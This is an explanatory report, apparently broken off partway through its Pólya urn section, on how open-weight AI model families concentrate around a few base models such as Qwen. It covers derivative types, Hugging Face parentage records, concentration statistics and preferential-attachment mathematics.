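# Preferential Attachment Among Base Models and the Reach of Upstream Safety Measures

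## What are base models, derivatives and preferential attachment?

A base model is an AI model that other people adapt instead of training one from scratch. The models they make from it are its derivatives, and a base model together with all its direct and indirect derivatives forms a family. Public websites now hold hundreds of thousands of derivatives, most descended from a small number of base models. One possible explanation is preferential attachment, a growth process in which newcomers tend to link to whatever already has many links. The pattern matters for AI safety because thousands of people build on the choices and mistakes of whoever trained a popular base model.

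### Weights, pretraining and post-training

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that set those strengths are called weights. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that Alibaba's Qwen team released in September 2024, has 7.61 billion parameters by the team's count, nearly all of them weights. Training adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs, and a checkpoint is one saved set of weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and train it further without the original data.

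*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides training into two main stages. In the first, pretraining, developers train the model on a huge body of general data. For a language model, this mostly means predicting the next piece of text. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2024) states that Qwen2.5 was pretrained on 18 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The resulting model continues a text fluently but makes a poor assistant, and Qwen advises against using the pretrained-only Qwen2.5-7B for conversation.

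Post-training turns a pretrained model into one people can talk to. The Qwen team post-trained Qwen2.5 first on over a million example responses, then with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens whatever led to the better ones. Harmlessness was one of the criteria for a better answer. Models learn to refuse dangerous requests mostly during post-training, so it matters a great deal whether a derivative descends from a pretrained-only checkpoint or a post-trained one.

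Post-training also takes far less compute. Even if each of a million examples had filled the 32,768-token window that the Qwen team used, two passes over them would come to about 66 billion tokens, under 0.4 percent of the pretraining data. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) report the GPU-hours used to train Olmo 3, a series of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. A GPU-hour is one specialised chip working for one hour. The shared base of the 7-billion-parameter models took 246,513 GPU-hours, including one early fine-tuning stage. The remaining work to make an instruction-following assistant took 4,169 GPU-hours, a ratio of 59 to 1. At 32 billion parameters the ratio was 157 to 1.

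The gap is sometimes narrower. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which generated very long practice answers during reinforcement learning, took 96,561 GPU-hours to post-train, about a twelfth of what its base took. These figures also cover only final runs. Experiments and failed runs made up over 91 percent of the compute in every post-training stage, against 68.5 percent in pretraining, so the gap is smaller when they are counted. *Olmo 3* (2025) puts the cost of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at $2.75 million, based on 56 days on 1,024 chips at $2 per chip-hour, with pretraining taking about 47 of those days. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

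An outsider who wants to adapt a finished model can spend much less than the Allen Institute did, because there is no need to retrain all the weights. The usual shortcut is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Take one table of weights, W, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. The developer freezes W and trains two thin tables beside it: B, with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A, with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W. For an input x, the adapted model computes

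$$Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

where r is the rank (here 16) and α sets how strongly the addition counts. B starts at zero, so at the first step the model behaves exactly as before. Together A and B hold 131,072 numbers, 128 times fewer than W.

*BQ-LoRA* (Park and Lee, 2026) reports that such an adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 20 megabytes. Training one on Qwen2.5-7B, with the frozen weights compressed, took at most 14.26 gigabytes of memory, which a good gaming graphics card has. A hobbyist can therefore train an adapter, while pretraining requires a well-funded organisation. That difference alone guarantees that derivatives will far outnumber base models, though it does not determine which base models they come from.

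### Four ways to make a derivative

The company Hugging Face runs the main public hub for sharing models. In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected the records of all 2,556,240 models on the hub in February 2026 and sorted the derivatives into four types.

| Type | What the maker does | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | Trains the parent's weights further on new data | 243,502 |
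| Adapter | Freezes the parent and trains a small add-on | 270,177 |
| Quantization | Stores the weights at lower precision to save memory | 124,908 |
| Merge | Combines the weights of several models by arithmetic, with no training | 14,455 |

The Qwen2.5-7B family shows how derivatives can build on one another. Qwen post-trained the base model, which had only been pretrained, and released the result as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which counts as a fine-tune. Qwen then quantized the instruction-tuned model. Its files total 15.23 gigabytes at the original 16-bit precision, while one of Qwen's popular 4-bit versions takes 4.68 gigabytes, small enough for an ordinary laptop. This step involved no training, so the compressed copy keeps whatever the instruction-tuned model had learned, apart from rounding errors.

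The merged descendant, *mergekit-ties-mtbkpmt* from the account mergekit-community, combines Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a programming model that Qwen developed from the same base model. The merging method, TIES, subtracts the weights of Qwen2.5-7B from those of each ingredient to get two sets of changes. It averages the two changes to a weight if they have the same sign and keeps the one larger in magnitude if they have opposite signs. It then adds the result to the weights of Qwen2.5-7B. This arithmetic makes sense only for models of identical shape and works best for related ones, so merging tends to combine models from the same family.

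The merge and the compressed copy descend separately from the instruction-tuned model. A safety flaw that Qwen introduced during post-training could therefore appear in both, while a flaw introduced by the compression would appear only in the compressed copy.

### How a hub records parentage

Nearly everything that researchers know about these families comes from a text field that uploaders fill in themselves. According to Hugging Face's documentation page *Model Cards*, the uploader can enter the parent's name, or a list of parents for a merge, after `base_model:` at the top of the model's descriptive file. Hugging Face's software then infers which of the four types the model belongs to, unless the uploader states it. A "model tree" on the model's page displays the result.

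The field's name is misleading, because it holds the model that the uploader started from, which need not be the root of the family. The documentation's own example of an entry is zephyr-7b-beta, which is itself a fine-tune of Mistral-7B. The company AxeronAI lists Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the "base model" of its *axeron-mf-37*, and the tree above it correctly shows Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B. "Parent" would be a better word. Someone who wants the root has to follow the parents upward to a model that has none.

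A model can be counted in these statistics after very little training. Axeron trained its model for 40 steps, and it is one of 2,974 listed fine-tunes of the same parent. Axeron used LoRA, but the tree lists the model as a fine-tune, not an adapter, because the upload is a complete 8-billion-parameter model.

The records also contain errors. Qwen's page for its own compressed copy of the instruction-tuned model shows a tree that runs directly from Qwen2.5-7B to the copy, leaving out the instruction-tuned model in between. Anyone who relied on that tree would conclude that the copy had never had safety training. In *Rombos-LLM-V2.5-Qwen-7b*, the user rombodawg describes merging the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions, but the hub lists the result as a fine-tune, and other people have since made 15 further merges from it. In *Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct GGUF*, the user raymsm named the parent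 in the description but left the machine-readable part empty or missing.

Wei and colleagues found some of the missing parents by searching several other fields when the main one was blank, but they still had a usable parent for only 750,495 models, about 29 percent of the total. Some of the rest have no parent. An unknown number have one that nobody recorded, so any count of a family's size is best read as a minimum.

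### Preferential attachment

Suppose that three equally good base models, A, B and C, appear on the same day. Ten developers then arrive one after another, and each makes a derivative of one of them. Each developer picks at random, but with a chance proportional to the number of derivatives a model already has, plus one. (Without the "plus one", nobody could ever pick a model that had none.) One run might go like this:

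| Developer | Derivatives so far (A, B, C) | Chance of picking A, B, C (%) | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 33, 33, 33 | A |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 50, 25, 25 | B |
| 3 | 1, 1, 0 | 40, 40, 20 | A |
| 4 | 2, 1, 0 | 50, 33, 17 | A |
| 5 | 3, 1, 0 | 57, 29, 14 | B |
| 6 | 3, 2, 0 | 50, 37.5, 12.5 | A |
| 7 | 4, 2, 0 | 56, 33, 11 | A |
| 8 | 5, 2, 0 | 60, 30, 10 | C |
| 9 | 5, 2, 1 | 55, 27, 18 | A |
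| 10 | 6, 2, 1 | 58, 25, 17 | A |

Model A finishes with seven derivatives, B with two and C with one. A was no better than the others. It happened to be chosen first, when all three were equally likely, and each derivative it gained made another more likely. On another run, C might have finished with the most. Lopsided results are normal under this rule. One of the three models ends up with at least seven of the ten derivatives about 45 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent if developers ignored popularity and chose each model with equal probability.

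Real developers choose deliberately rather than at random, but they have sensible reasons to favour a popular model. It has more tutorials, more supporting software, and more users who have already hit the same bugs.

Researchers in several fields developed the idea separately. In 1925 the statistician Udny Yule used a process of this kind to explain why a few biological genera contain many species while most contain one or two. Herbert Simon generalised the mathematics in 1955 and applied it to word frequencies and city populations, among other things. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, developed a version for scientific citations in 1976 and called it cumulative advantage. The physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert proposed a similar model in 1999 for networks such as the World Wide Web, and their name for it, preferential attachment, became the usual one.

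These cases all have heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are far larger and more common than in a bell curve, and a few items hold a large part of the total. The weights of loaves from a bakery, by contrast, follow a bell curve. If the average is 500 grams and the standard deviation is 10, a loaf of 530 grams or more turns up about once in 740, and a loaf of 550 grams or more about once in 3.5 million. A one-kilogram loaf never turns up, and no single loaf matters to the bakery's total. Wei and colleagues found that the number of derivatives per model is heavy-tailed, with most models having none and a few having thousands.

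A power law is one kind of heavy tail. In a power law with exponent 2, items ten times as large are a hundred times as rare, whether the sizes compared are 10 and 100 or 1,000 and 10,000. Preferential attachment produces power laws when new items that can receive links keep arriving. Other processes also produce heavy tails, commonly a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of size follows a bell curve. Over a limited range, a lognormal can be hard to distinguish from a power law, so the very uneven sizes of model families are consistent with preferential attachment but don't prove it.

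That leaves two questions, which are easy to confuse. The first is whether the leading base models pulled ahead because popularity attracts developers, or because they were better, earlier, or free of awkward licence terms. The answer bears on how long their lead will last and whether anyone could change it. The second is about the consequences for safety: how much of a developer's work on a base model survives in its derivatives, how many of them it reaches, and what happens when the base model has a flaw. Much of the second question can be answered without the first, because the same 2,974 fine-tunes inherited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's weights whether it became popular through merit or luck. But the cause matters for predicting which base model will have thousands of derivatives next year.

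## How concentrated is the ancestry of fine-tuned models?

Alibaba's Qwen models have more recorded derivatives than any other developer's. Hugging Face (2026) put the number above 170,000 in its fall report, released on 30 November, according to the Chinese news article *Hugging Face最新报告* (凤凰网, 2026). The hub then held over 3 million public models, so Qwen derivatives made up about 6 percent of them.

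According to Hugging Face's summer report from August 2026, quoted by Constellation Research, Qwen had 151,448 derivatives, 2.6 times as many as all of Meta's models and 4.7 times as many as Meta's Llama series. Google came second with 82,506. Unsloth, a community account that republishes other developers' models in compressed and ready-to-fine-tune forms, came third. Developers added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day through the first seven months of the year, which is consistent with the later figure of 170,000.

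The largest models show the same dependence. Between January and July 2026, most of the open models with more than 100 billion parameters that American organisations released were fine-tunes, compressed copies or hardware adaptations of Chinese models, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese financial news article on the summer report.

### Derivatives by developer

A table on Hugging Face breaks the derivatives down by organisation and type. These are some of its largest entries, with the average per parent added:

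| Account | Derivatives | Parent models | Average per parent | Fine-tunes | Adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 134,553 | 271 | 497 | 28,908 | 94,320 |
| Google | 74,703 | 350 | 213 | 32,433 | 38,865 |
| Black Forest Labs | 38,823 | 17 | 2,284 | 812 | 37,779 |
| Meta | 38,818 | 72 | 539 | 21,056 | 13,225 |
| OpenAI | 16,596 | 30 | 553 | 12,304 | 3,592 |
| Facebook | 14,116 | 404 | 35 | 12,056 | 1,624 |
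| Mistral AI | 13,554 | 55 | 246 | 4,388 | 5,974 |

The table has no date or description of method. Qwen's total is 16,895 below the August figure, and growth of 180 to 210 a day would place the count around May 2026. This estimate assumes that the two counts used similar methods, but the methods must differ somewhat because Unsloth is missing from the table. The merges column contains only zeros, although Wei and colleagues found 14,455 merges on the hub in February. Meta also appears twice because its older account, "facebook", is listed separately.

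Qwen's derivatives equal about 18 percent of the 750,495 models with a usable parent in Wei and colleagues' data, and no developer comes close to a majority. The nine largest developers together have about half, counting Meta's two accounts as one and combining Google's separate account for its T5 models with its main one. The hub grew between February and May, so the true shares were probably a little lower.

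Qwen's lead also depends on adapters, which make up 70 percent of its derivatives. If only complete fine-tuned models count, Google's two accounts rank first with 35,682, Meta's two rank second with 33,112, and Qwen drops to third. The labels are unreliable, as Axeron's LoRA-trained "fine-tune" showed. But there is no reason to exclude adapters when studying inheritance, because an adapter runs on top of its parent's unchanged weights.

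### Two measures of concentration

Economists often summarise a market's concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. They square each supplier's share and add the squares:

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_i s_i^2$$

The index is 1 for a single supplier and 0.1 for ten equal suppliers. In the earlier example, where models A, B and C ended with seven, two and one of the ten derivatives, it is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal suppliers that would be just as concentrated, here slightly under two. The index is also the probability that two derivatives, each drawn at random from the full set, have the same ancestor, which makes it suitable for questions about shared flaws.

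The Gini coefficient compares every item with every other:

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

Here x_i is the number of derivatives of model i, n is the number of models, and x̄ is the average number of derivatives per model. The result is 0 if all models have the same number of derivatives and close to 1 if one model out of many has all of them. For A, B and C it is 0.40.

Now suppose seven more models were available and nobody used them. The HHI would stay at 0.54, but the Gini coefficient would jump to 0.82. Because anyone can upload a model to a public hub, the Gini coefficient there is close to its maximum almost regardless of how downloads are split among the leading models. According to 华尔街见闻's account of the summer report, 85.6 percent of the models on the hub had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5 percent of repositories accounted for 99.2 percent of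 all downloads. The last two figures alone imply a Gini coefficient of at least 0.977. But 1.5 percent of 2.96 million repositories is about 44,000, and if those had equal shares, the HHI would be roughly 0.00002, which indicates almost no concentration.

The 1.5 percent figure therefore mostly reflects how many uploads go unused, and the HHI is more informative about ancestry. For the 20 organisations in the derivatives table, with the Meta and Google accounts combined, the HHI is 0.17, equivalent to six developers with equal shares. If the shares are calculated from Wei and colleagues' total instead, it falls to a little over 0.05, equivalent to 18 or 19 developers. The second figure better represents the whole hub, though it mixes two sources. By either measure, the developers of base models are far more concentrated than the people who fine-tune them, but still some way from a monopoly.

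### What counts as one ancestor?

All these figures treat a developer as one ancestor. This is convenient because account names are easy to count, but a developer's models may have little in common. For example, Google's 350 parent models include both BERT, a 2018 model that turns text into numerical representations for tasks such as classification, and Gemma, a recent series of chat models.

Models from the same release can have separate weights. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B have different shapes, so one cannot be a further-trained copy of the other. If someone tampered with the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, derivatives of Qwen2.5-14B would not inherit the tampering. But if the Qwen team had failed to remove harmful material from training data that both models used, derivatives of both could be affected. A bad decision about which requests a model should refuse might affect every release that followed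 the same policy. The right unit of ancestry therefore depends on the flaw or safety measure. It is a checkpoint for tampering, a release series for shared data, and sometimes a whole developer for policy.

The HHI depends heavily on whether each organisation or each parent model counts as an ancestor. If each organisation's derivatives were spread evenly over its parent models, counting parent models separately would reduce the index for the 20 organisations in the table from 0.17 to 0.0013, equivalent to almost 800 equal ancestors. The true value must be higher because the spread is very uneven. Qwen's parent models have an average of 107 fine-tunes each, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone lists 2,974. Downloads are uneven too. In December 2025, five small Qwen3 models had more downloads than all the models that Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* tracked from OpenAI,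 Mistral AI, Nvidia and three Chinese developers combined.

There is also an error in the opposite direction, because the "parent models" in the table are repositories that somebody built on, and several of them may hold versions of the same weights. Qwen2.5-7B, its instruction-tuned version and the compressed copies of that version could all appear among Qwen's 271. Counting only the models that Qwen pretrained separately would give a much smaller number. An exact HHI for pretrained checkpoints would require tracing every chain of parents to its root, which gaps in the records make impossible for many models.

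Developers rank differently by total derivatives than by derivatives per parent model. Black Forest Labs, a German company that makes the FLUX image generators, has less than a third as many derivatives as Qwen, but they come from only 17 parent models. Its average of 2,284 derivatives per parent is over four times Qwen's. Almost all FLUX derivatives are adapters, which people commonly use to teach an image generator a particular style or subject. Someone changing a single checkpoint might influence more derivatives by choosing a FLUX model than a typical Qwen model.

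Intermediaries also complicate the count of derivatives. Developers who fine-tune Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model can truthfully name Unsloth as the parent. Crediting the immediate parent makes Unsloth the third-largest source of derivatives on the hub, while crediting the root assigns those derivatives to Qwen, Meta or whoever trained the original. The root is the better choice for studying inherited behaviour, since Unsloth did not pretrain these models. The immediate parent also matters, because a mistake Unsloth made while converting a model would reach everyone who built on its copy.

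### Download history, 2020 to 2025

Download records go back further than the derivative counts. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's internal logs of weekly downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. It counts at most one download per user per day and excludes models with fewer than 200 total downloads, which leaves 851,000 of the hub's 1.88 million models and 97.6 percent of all downloads.

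Download counts also overstate the use of old models, because automated software keeps fetching them. For example, vLLM, a popular program for running language models, downloads Meta's small OPT-125M model in its automated tests, although hardly anyone has another use for the model. Longpre and colleagues therefore counted only downloads of models under a year old in their main results. When tracing developers' shares over time, they also credited a derivative's downloads to its base model, which comes closer to measuring ancestry.

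They found that concentration was highest before late 2022, when Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40 and 60 percent of downloads and the top 100 developers had over 90 percent. Of the 2021 HHIs for developers and countries, one was around 0.3 and the other around 0.6. The higher figure is presumably for countries, since three companies with at most 60 percent of downloads between them could not produce a developer index of 0.6.

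Concentration then fell sharply. The image generator Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022 with its weights freely available, and thousands of hobbyists began making adapters for it. Models of its type went from under 1 percent of downloads to 20 percent in about a year. The share belonging to developers outside the top 20 rose from 20 percent to more than 50 percent. In 2025 concentration rose again, whether measured by model, developer or country. DeepSeek and Qwen together accounted for 14 percent of downloads of new models in the year to August 2025.

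However, the one-year limit removes real use of old models along with automated downloads, so an old model can never appear dominant. In the summer report's unfiltered figures, by contrast, 13 of the 25 most-downloaded models in 2026 dated from 2022 and none from 2026. One of the 25, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which converts sentences into numbers for search software, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. Some of those downloads were surely servers fetching the same file each time they restarted, but many working search systems rely on a model of this kind.

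The true figure for old models probably lies between the filtered and unfiltered ones. Neither measures how many people fine-tune these models, because a developer can make a hundred derivatives from a single download, while a testing script can download a model every day without producing any.

Downloads are an equally poor measure of deployment, because a company can download a model once and serve it to millions of customers. 华尔街见闻 reports that models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 percent of all downloads of models whose size is known, while those with over 100 billion account for 1 percent. Few individuals have the hardware to run models that large, so much of their use goes through companies that host them, and one download by such a company may account for a very large number of conversations.

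### Errors in the counts

Missing parent records are the largest known gap. If the derivatives with no recorded parent had the same mix of ancestors as the rest, the totals would be too low but the shares would be right. The mix probably differs somewhat, though. Uploads from before the `base_model:` field became routine may more often lack a recorded parent, in which case the records understate older ancestors such as BERT. Longpre and colleagues faced similar gaps and paid trained annotators to fill in details, including parentage, for 2,875 of the most-downloaded models, but doing this by hand for 3 million models isn't feasible.

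Automation raises the counts. 凤凰网 notes that about one in seven new repositories in September 2026 came from software that identified itself as an AI agent. Repositories on the hub include datasets and small applications as well as models, so this figure is not the share of derivatives that are automated. Because of automation, an upload is now weaker evidence that a developer weighed the alternatives before choosing a parent model.

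Bulk uploading by people has a similar effect. In its fall count of scientific datasets, Hugging Face excluded mass uploads by a few accounts, which would have distorted the total. Bulk uploading may also explain some patterns in the derivatives table. Five parent models from the account Gensyn have 3,183 derivatives, all but seven of them fine-tunes. That might reflect thousands of independent decisions, but an automated training program would produce the same pattern.

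Compressed copies raise a different problem, since one popular fine-tune may appear in a dozen file formats from several uploaders. All the copies inherit the same behaviour, so they matter for how widely a flaw spreads, but they provide almost no evidence of how many developers chose a given ancestor. The number of repositories that declare support for GGUF, a common format for running compressed models on personal computers, rose by 464 percent in the first seven months of 2026, according to the summer report. The total number of model repositories rose by about 22 percent.

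Even simple totals from the same hub can differ between analyses. Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads in August 2025. In the summer report a year later, 85.6 percent of models had fewer than 200 downloads, which leaves only about 426,000 with at least that many. Lifetime downloads cannot fall, so unless users deleted hundreds of thousands of these models, the two analyses must have used different counting methods.

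Alibaba's own figure differs even more. The company told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had "300,000-plus derivatives", at almost the same time as Hugging Face counted 151,448. Alibaba may have included derivatives on other platforms, such as its own hub ModelScope, or indirect descendants that Hugging Face credited to other developers. It also has a commercial interest in reporting a large number. Hugging Face's figure is better for comparing developers because it was counted at the same time as those for Google and Meta.

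One way to reduce the noise is to exclude most of the hub's models. Lambert and Brand (2026) analyzed only about 1,500 prominent open language models, combining data on downloads, derivatives, performance and the use of hosted models. They found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then extended their lead. This agrees with the broader counts, which offers some reassurance that Qwen's position is not just a product of spam and duplicate uploads.

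### Which models scientists use

Scientific papers provide evidence that doesn't depend on uploads or downloads. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21.3 million full-text articles for the names of language models. Trained classifiers removed false matches, such as "solar" in a paper about energy, and passages that mentioned a model but didn't report using it. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. The classifier that separated use from mention was right 89 percent of the time in testing, which is good enough for broad trends.

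Dunivin separated papers that used one family of models from those that used several. "Family" here means a brand such as Qwen or GPT, which is broader than a set of models with shared weights. The single-family papers are more revealing because their authors had to choose. In the first half of 2026, 44.2 percent of these papers used OpenAI's GPT models, 22.0 percent used Qwen, 8.6 percent used Llama and 3.0 percent used DeepSeek. Qwen accounted for half of the single-family papers that used open-weight models. The HHI among open-weight families is about 0.3, well above the figure for derivatives on the hub, partly because the hub also contains image, speech and robotics models with their own ancestors.

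Among papers that compared several model families, 62.1 percent included Qwen and 64.6 percent included GPT. But Qwen accounted for only 30 percent of all open-weight uses in those papers, as one would expect, since comparing families means using several of them.

Model choice also varied widely by country. After adjusting for date and research field, Dunivin estimated that 37.1 percent of single-family papers with a Chinese institutional affiliation used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9.2 percent of papers with no visible link to China. These estimates are less certain than the overall shares, because Dunivin could establish a country for only 39.5 percent of the 2026 papers that relied on Qwen. If the difference is close to that large, a worldwide average hides communities that favour quite different base models.

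The study is limited as evidence about ancestry because it counts testing a model or asking it to label data as use, even without fine-tuning. It does show that Qwen's popularity extends to people who had to name their model in print. It also shows how much of the field the hub leaves out, since GPT was still the most common choice and most GPT models have never had public weights.

### Fine-tunes outside the public record

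Companies need not publish the models they fine-tune, so public counts miss some descendants of base models. According to Interconnects, Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built its Composer model by fine-tuning a large Chinese open model. Composer is widely used, but it isn't counted as a descendant of that model because Cursor offers it only as a service and doesn't release the weights. Many other fine-tuned models are probably uncounted for the same reason. The journalist 龙 reports in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* that half of the Fortune 500 companies host their own private or open models on Hugging Face, and public counts cannot include the private ones.

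Fine-tunes of closed models are even harder to count. Some developers have let customers fine-tune a model through an API. The customer supplies examples, and the developer trains the model and keeps the resulting weights on its own servers, so only the developer knows how many such models exist. Longpre and colleagues cite an estimate that closed models account for about 80 percent of model usage and 95 percent of revenue, so there could be many fine-tunes of them. But usage is only a rough guide, because most people who use a closed model never fine-tune it.

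Nobody can establish from public data that most fine-tuned AI systems descend from a few base models, because the ratio of hidden to public fine-tunes and the ancestry of the hidden ones are unknown. Suppose there were four hidden fine-tunes for every public one, and half of the public ones descended from models made by the nine leading developers on the hub. If 90 percent of the hidden ones also did, those developers' overall share would be 82 percent. If only 20 percent did, it would be 26 percent.

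The hidden fine-tunes probably still don't have very diverse ancestors, because few organisations can afford to pretrain a capable model and only a handful of companies have offered fine-tuning of a leading closed one. Including the hidden models might well change which ancestors rank highest, with GPT models joining Qwen near the top. It would be less likely to reveal hundreds of important ancestors missing from the public records.

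## What does preferential attachment predict about model families?

Preferential attachment predicts how many models will be very popular, which ones will lead, and how well a late arrival can do. These predictions depend on the details of the growth rule. Some of them also hold when developers ignore popularity, so observing them on a model hub would not show that popularity attracts developers.

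### Price's process for counting children

Newman (2008), in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, solves a general version of the process Price proposed for citations. The process carries over to AI models if derivative models take the place of citing papers.

Suppose models arrive one at a time, each adapted from one existing model. The new model's maker picks model i with probability proportional to k_i + a, where k_i is the number of children (direct derivatives) model i has and a is a positive constant. In the earlier example with models A, B and C, a was 1. Price also used a = 1, which amounts to counting a paper's publication as its first citation.

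When n models exist, there are about n links between parents and children, so the weights of all the models add up to n(1 + a). The probability that the next newcomer adapts model i is therefore

$$\frac{k_i + a}{n(1+a)}$$

Now let p_k be the share of models that have exactly k children, and suppose n is large enough for these shares to have settled. The next newcomer adapts some model with k children with probability (k + a)p_k/(1 + a). If that happens, one model leaves the group with k children. If the newcomer adapts a model with k − 1 children instead, one model joins the group. For the share to stay steady, the group must grow by p_k models per arrival on average, so for k of 1 or more

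$$p_k = \frac{(k-1+a)\,p_{k-1} - (k+a)\,p_k}{1+a}$$

Rearranging gives

$$\frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}} = \frac{k-1+a}{k+1+2a} = 1 - \frac{2+a}{k+1+2a}$$

When k is large, each additional child lowers the share by a fraction of about (2 + a)/k, which is the rate at which a power law with exponent 2 + a falls. Dorogovtsev, Mendes and Samukhin reached the same exponent through a longer derivation in *Structure of Growing Networks*.

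With a = 1, two-thirds of models have no children, one in 66 has ten or more, and one in 5,151 has a hundred or more. If developers chose parents uniformly at random, half the models would have no children and one in 1,024 would have ten or more. Only about one in 10³⁰ would have a hundred or more, so a hub of any realistic size would have no such models.

Because a is positive, the exponent is always above 2. Each new model adds one link, so the average number of children per model stays at about one, whereas a power law with an exponent of 2 or less has an infinite average. *Accelerated growth of networks* shows that the exponent can fall below 2 if the number of links per new node keeps rising. On a model hub, that would require merges with more and more parents.

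The same process implies that the oldest models lead. On average, model i gains children at a rate of (k_i + a)/(n(1 + a)) per arrival. Solving for the i-th model to arrive gives

$$k_i = a\left[\left(\frac{n}{i}\right)^{1/(1+a)} - 1\right]$$

On a hub with a million models and a = 1, the expected number of children is 99 for the 100th model, nine for the 10,000th, and 0.4 for the 500,000th. Late models are unlikely to catch up by chance. The 10,000th model has a 35 percent chance of at least ten children, while the 500,000th has about one chance in 215,000. Newman found a similar advantage for early papers on network theory. The first 10 percent averaged 101 citations and the next 10 percent averaged 26, though some late papers received far more citations than preferential attachment can explain.

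### From children to families

Counting only a popular model's direct derivatives understates its influence, because those derivatives have derivatives of their own. For inherited flaws, it is often better to count the whole family. Simon's 1955 process describes how families grow, and Dodds, Dewhurst and colleagues (2016) reanalysed that process in *Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage*.

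The process starts with one root, a model with no parent. Each new model is another root with probability r. Otherwise, its developer picks a parent uniformly at random from all existing models, and the new model joins the parent's family. A family of 900 models contains nine times as many possible parents as a family of 100, so it is nine times as likely to gain the next derivative. Families therefore grow by preferential attachment even though developers choose individual parents without regard to popularity.

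A family with s of the n existing models gains the next newcomer with probability (1 − r)s/n. If its root arrived when there were n₀ models, its size grows on average roughly as

$$s = \left(\frac{n}{n_0}\right)^{1-r}$$

To have more than S members, a family must have started before n₀ reached n·S^(−1/(1−r)). Roots arrive at a steady rate, so the share of families with more than S members is S^(−1/(1−r)). The exponent for families of exactly a given size is one higher:

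$$1 + \frac{1}{1-r}$$

This derivation treats growth as smooth, but Simon's analysis of the random process gives the same exponent.

For example, the network that Wei and colleagues reconstructed has 685,139 models, of which 61,386 are roots. That makes r about 0.09 and the exponent 1 + 1/0.91 = 2.10. Families with at least ten times a given number of models should be about 13 times as rare as families with at least that number.

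The first root does even better than this power law implies. Dodds and colleagues show that its expected family size is n^(1−r)/Γ(2 − r), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of factorials to numbers that aren't whole. Its expected share of all models is

$$\frac{n^{-r}}{\Gamma(2-r)} = \frac{685{,}139^{-0.09}}{\Gamma(1.91)} = \frac{0.298}{0.965} \approx 0.31$$

The expected number of descendants for the first root is about 212,000, or 31 percent of all models on the hub, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The second root is, on average, roughly the twelfth model to arrive, and a root arriving at that point has an expected share of 3 percent.

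The 31 percent figure depends heavily on the model's assumptions, however. A root appears in Wei and colleagues' network only if some other model names it as a parent, whereas Simon's process leaves a share 1/(2 − r) of roots, slightly over half, with no derivatives. Adding the missing childless roots doubles r to 0.18. The exponent then rises only to 2.22, but the first root's expected share drops to 9 percent. If ten roots had existed from the beginning, with r still at 0.09, each one's expected share would be 3.7 percent. The calculation shows how large an advantage can arise without any difference in quality, but it isn't a forecast for BERT or any other early release, because no real hub began with a single model.

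Arrival order also only loosely predicts a family's final rank. Dodds and colleagues simulated the process 1,000 times, and for any given family from roughly the tenth arrival onward, the middle 95 percent of final ranks spanned a factor of about 100.

### What family sizes can't reveal

Suppose developers do favour popular parents, following Price's rule with a = 1, and 9 percent of new models are roots. A family with s members has s − 1 parent-child links, so its members' total weight is (1 + a)s − 1, which is again nearly proportional to its size. The exponent for family sizes is then 2.05, compared with 2.10 when developers ignore popularity. Missing parent records could easily hide such a small difference.

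The two cases differ far more in the number of children per model. When developers choose parents uniformly at random, the number of models halves with each extra child, as Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz derive in *Connectivity of Growing Random Networks*. Under Price's rule, it falls more slowly, following a power law. A few huge families are therefore weak evidence that popularity attracts developers, but a few models with thousands of direct derivatives are better evidence that something draws developers to particular parents.

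Simon's result would fail if developers adapted only roots, never derivatives, and chose among them uniformly, because each family would then contain only one possible parent, however large it grew. With r = 0.09, the first root's family would have an expected size of about 118 models out of 685,139, or under 0.02 percent, and very large families would be exponentially rare. If developers adapted only roots but chose each with probability proportional to its number of children plus one, the weights would equal the family sizes, and Simon's power law would return.

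On real model hubs, people adapt both base models and their derivatives. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has thousands of fine-tunes, is itself a derivative. The more often people build on derivatives, the less a preference for popular models is needed to explain large families.

### Early chance and the Pólya urn

A Pólya urn can model how much of a family's lead is luck. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball, which represent two equally good roots that appear on the same day. We repeatedly draw a ball at random and put it back with another of the same colour. Each added ball stands for a derivative.

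After n draws, the chance of any particular sequence with j reds and n − j blacks is

$$\frac{j!\,(n-j)!}{(n+1)!}$$

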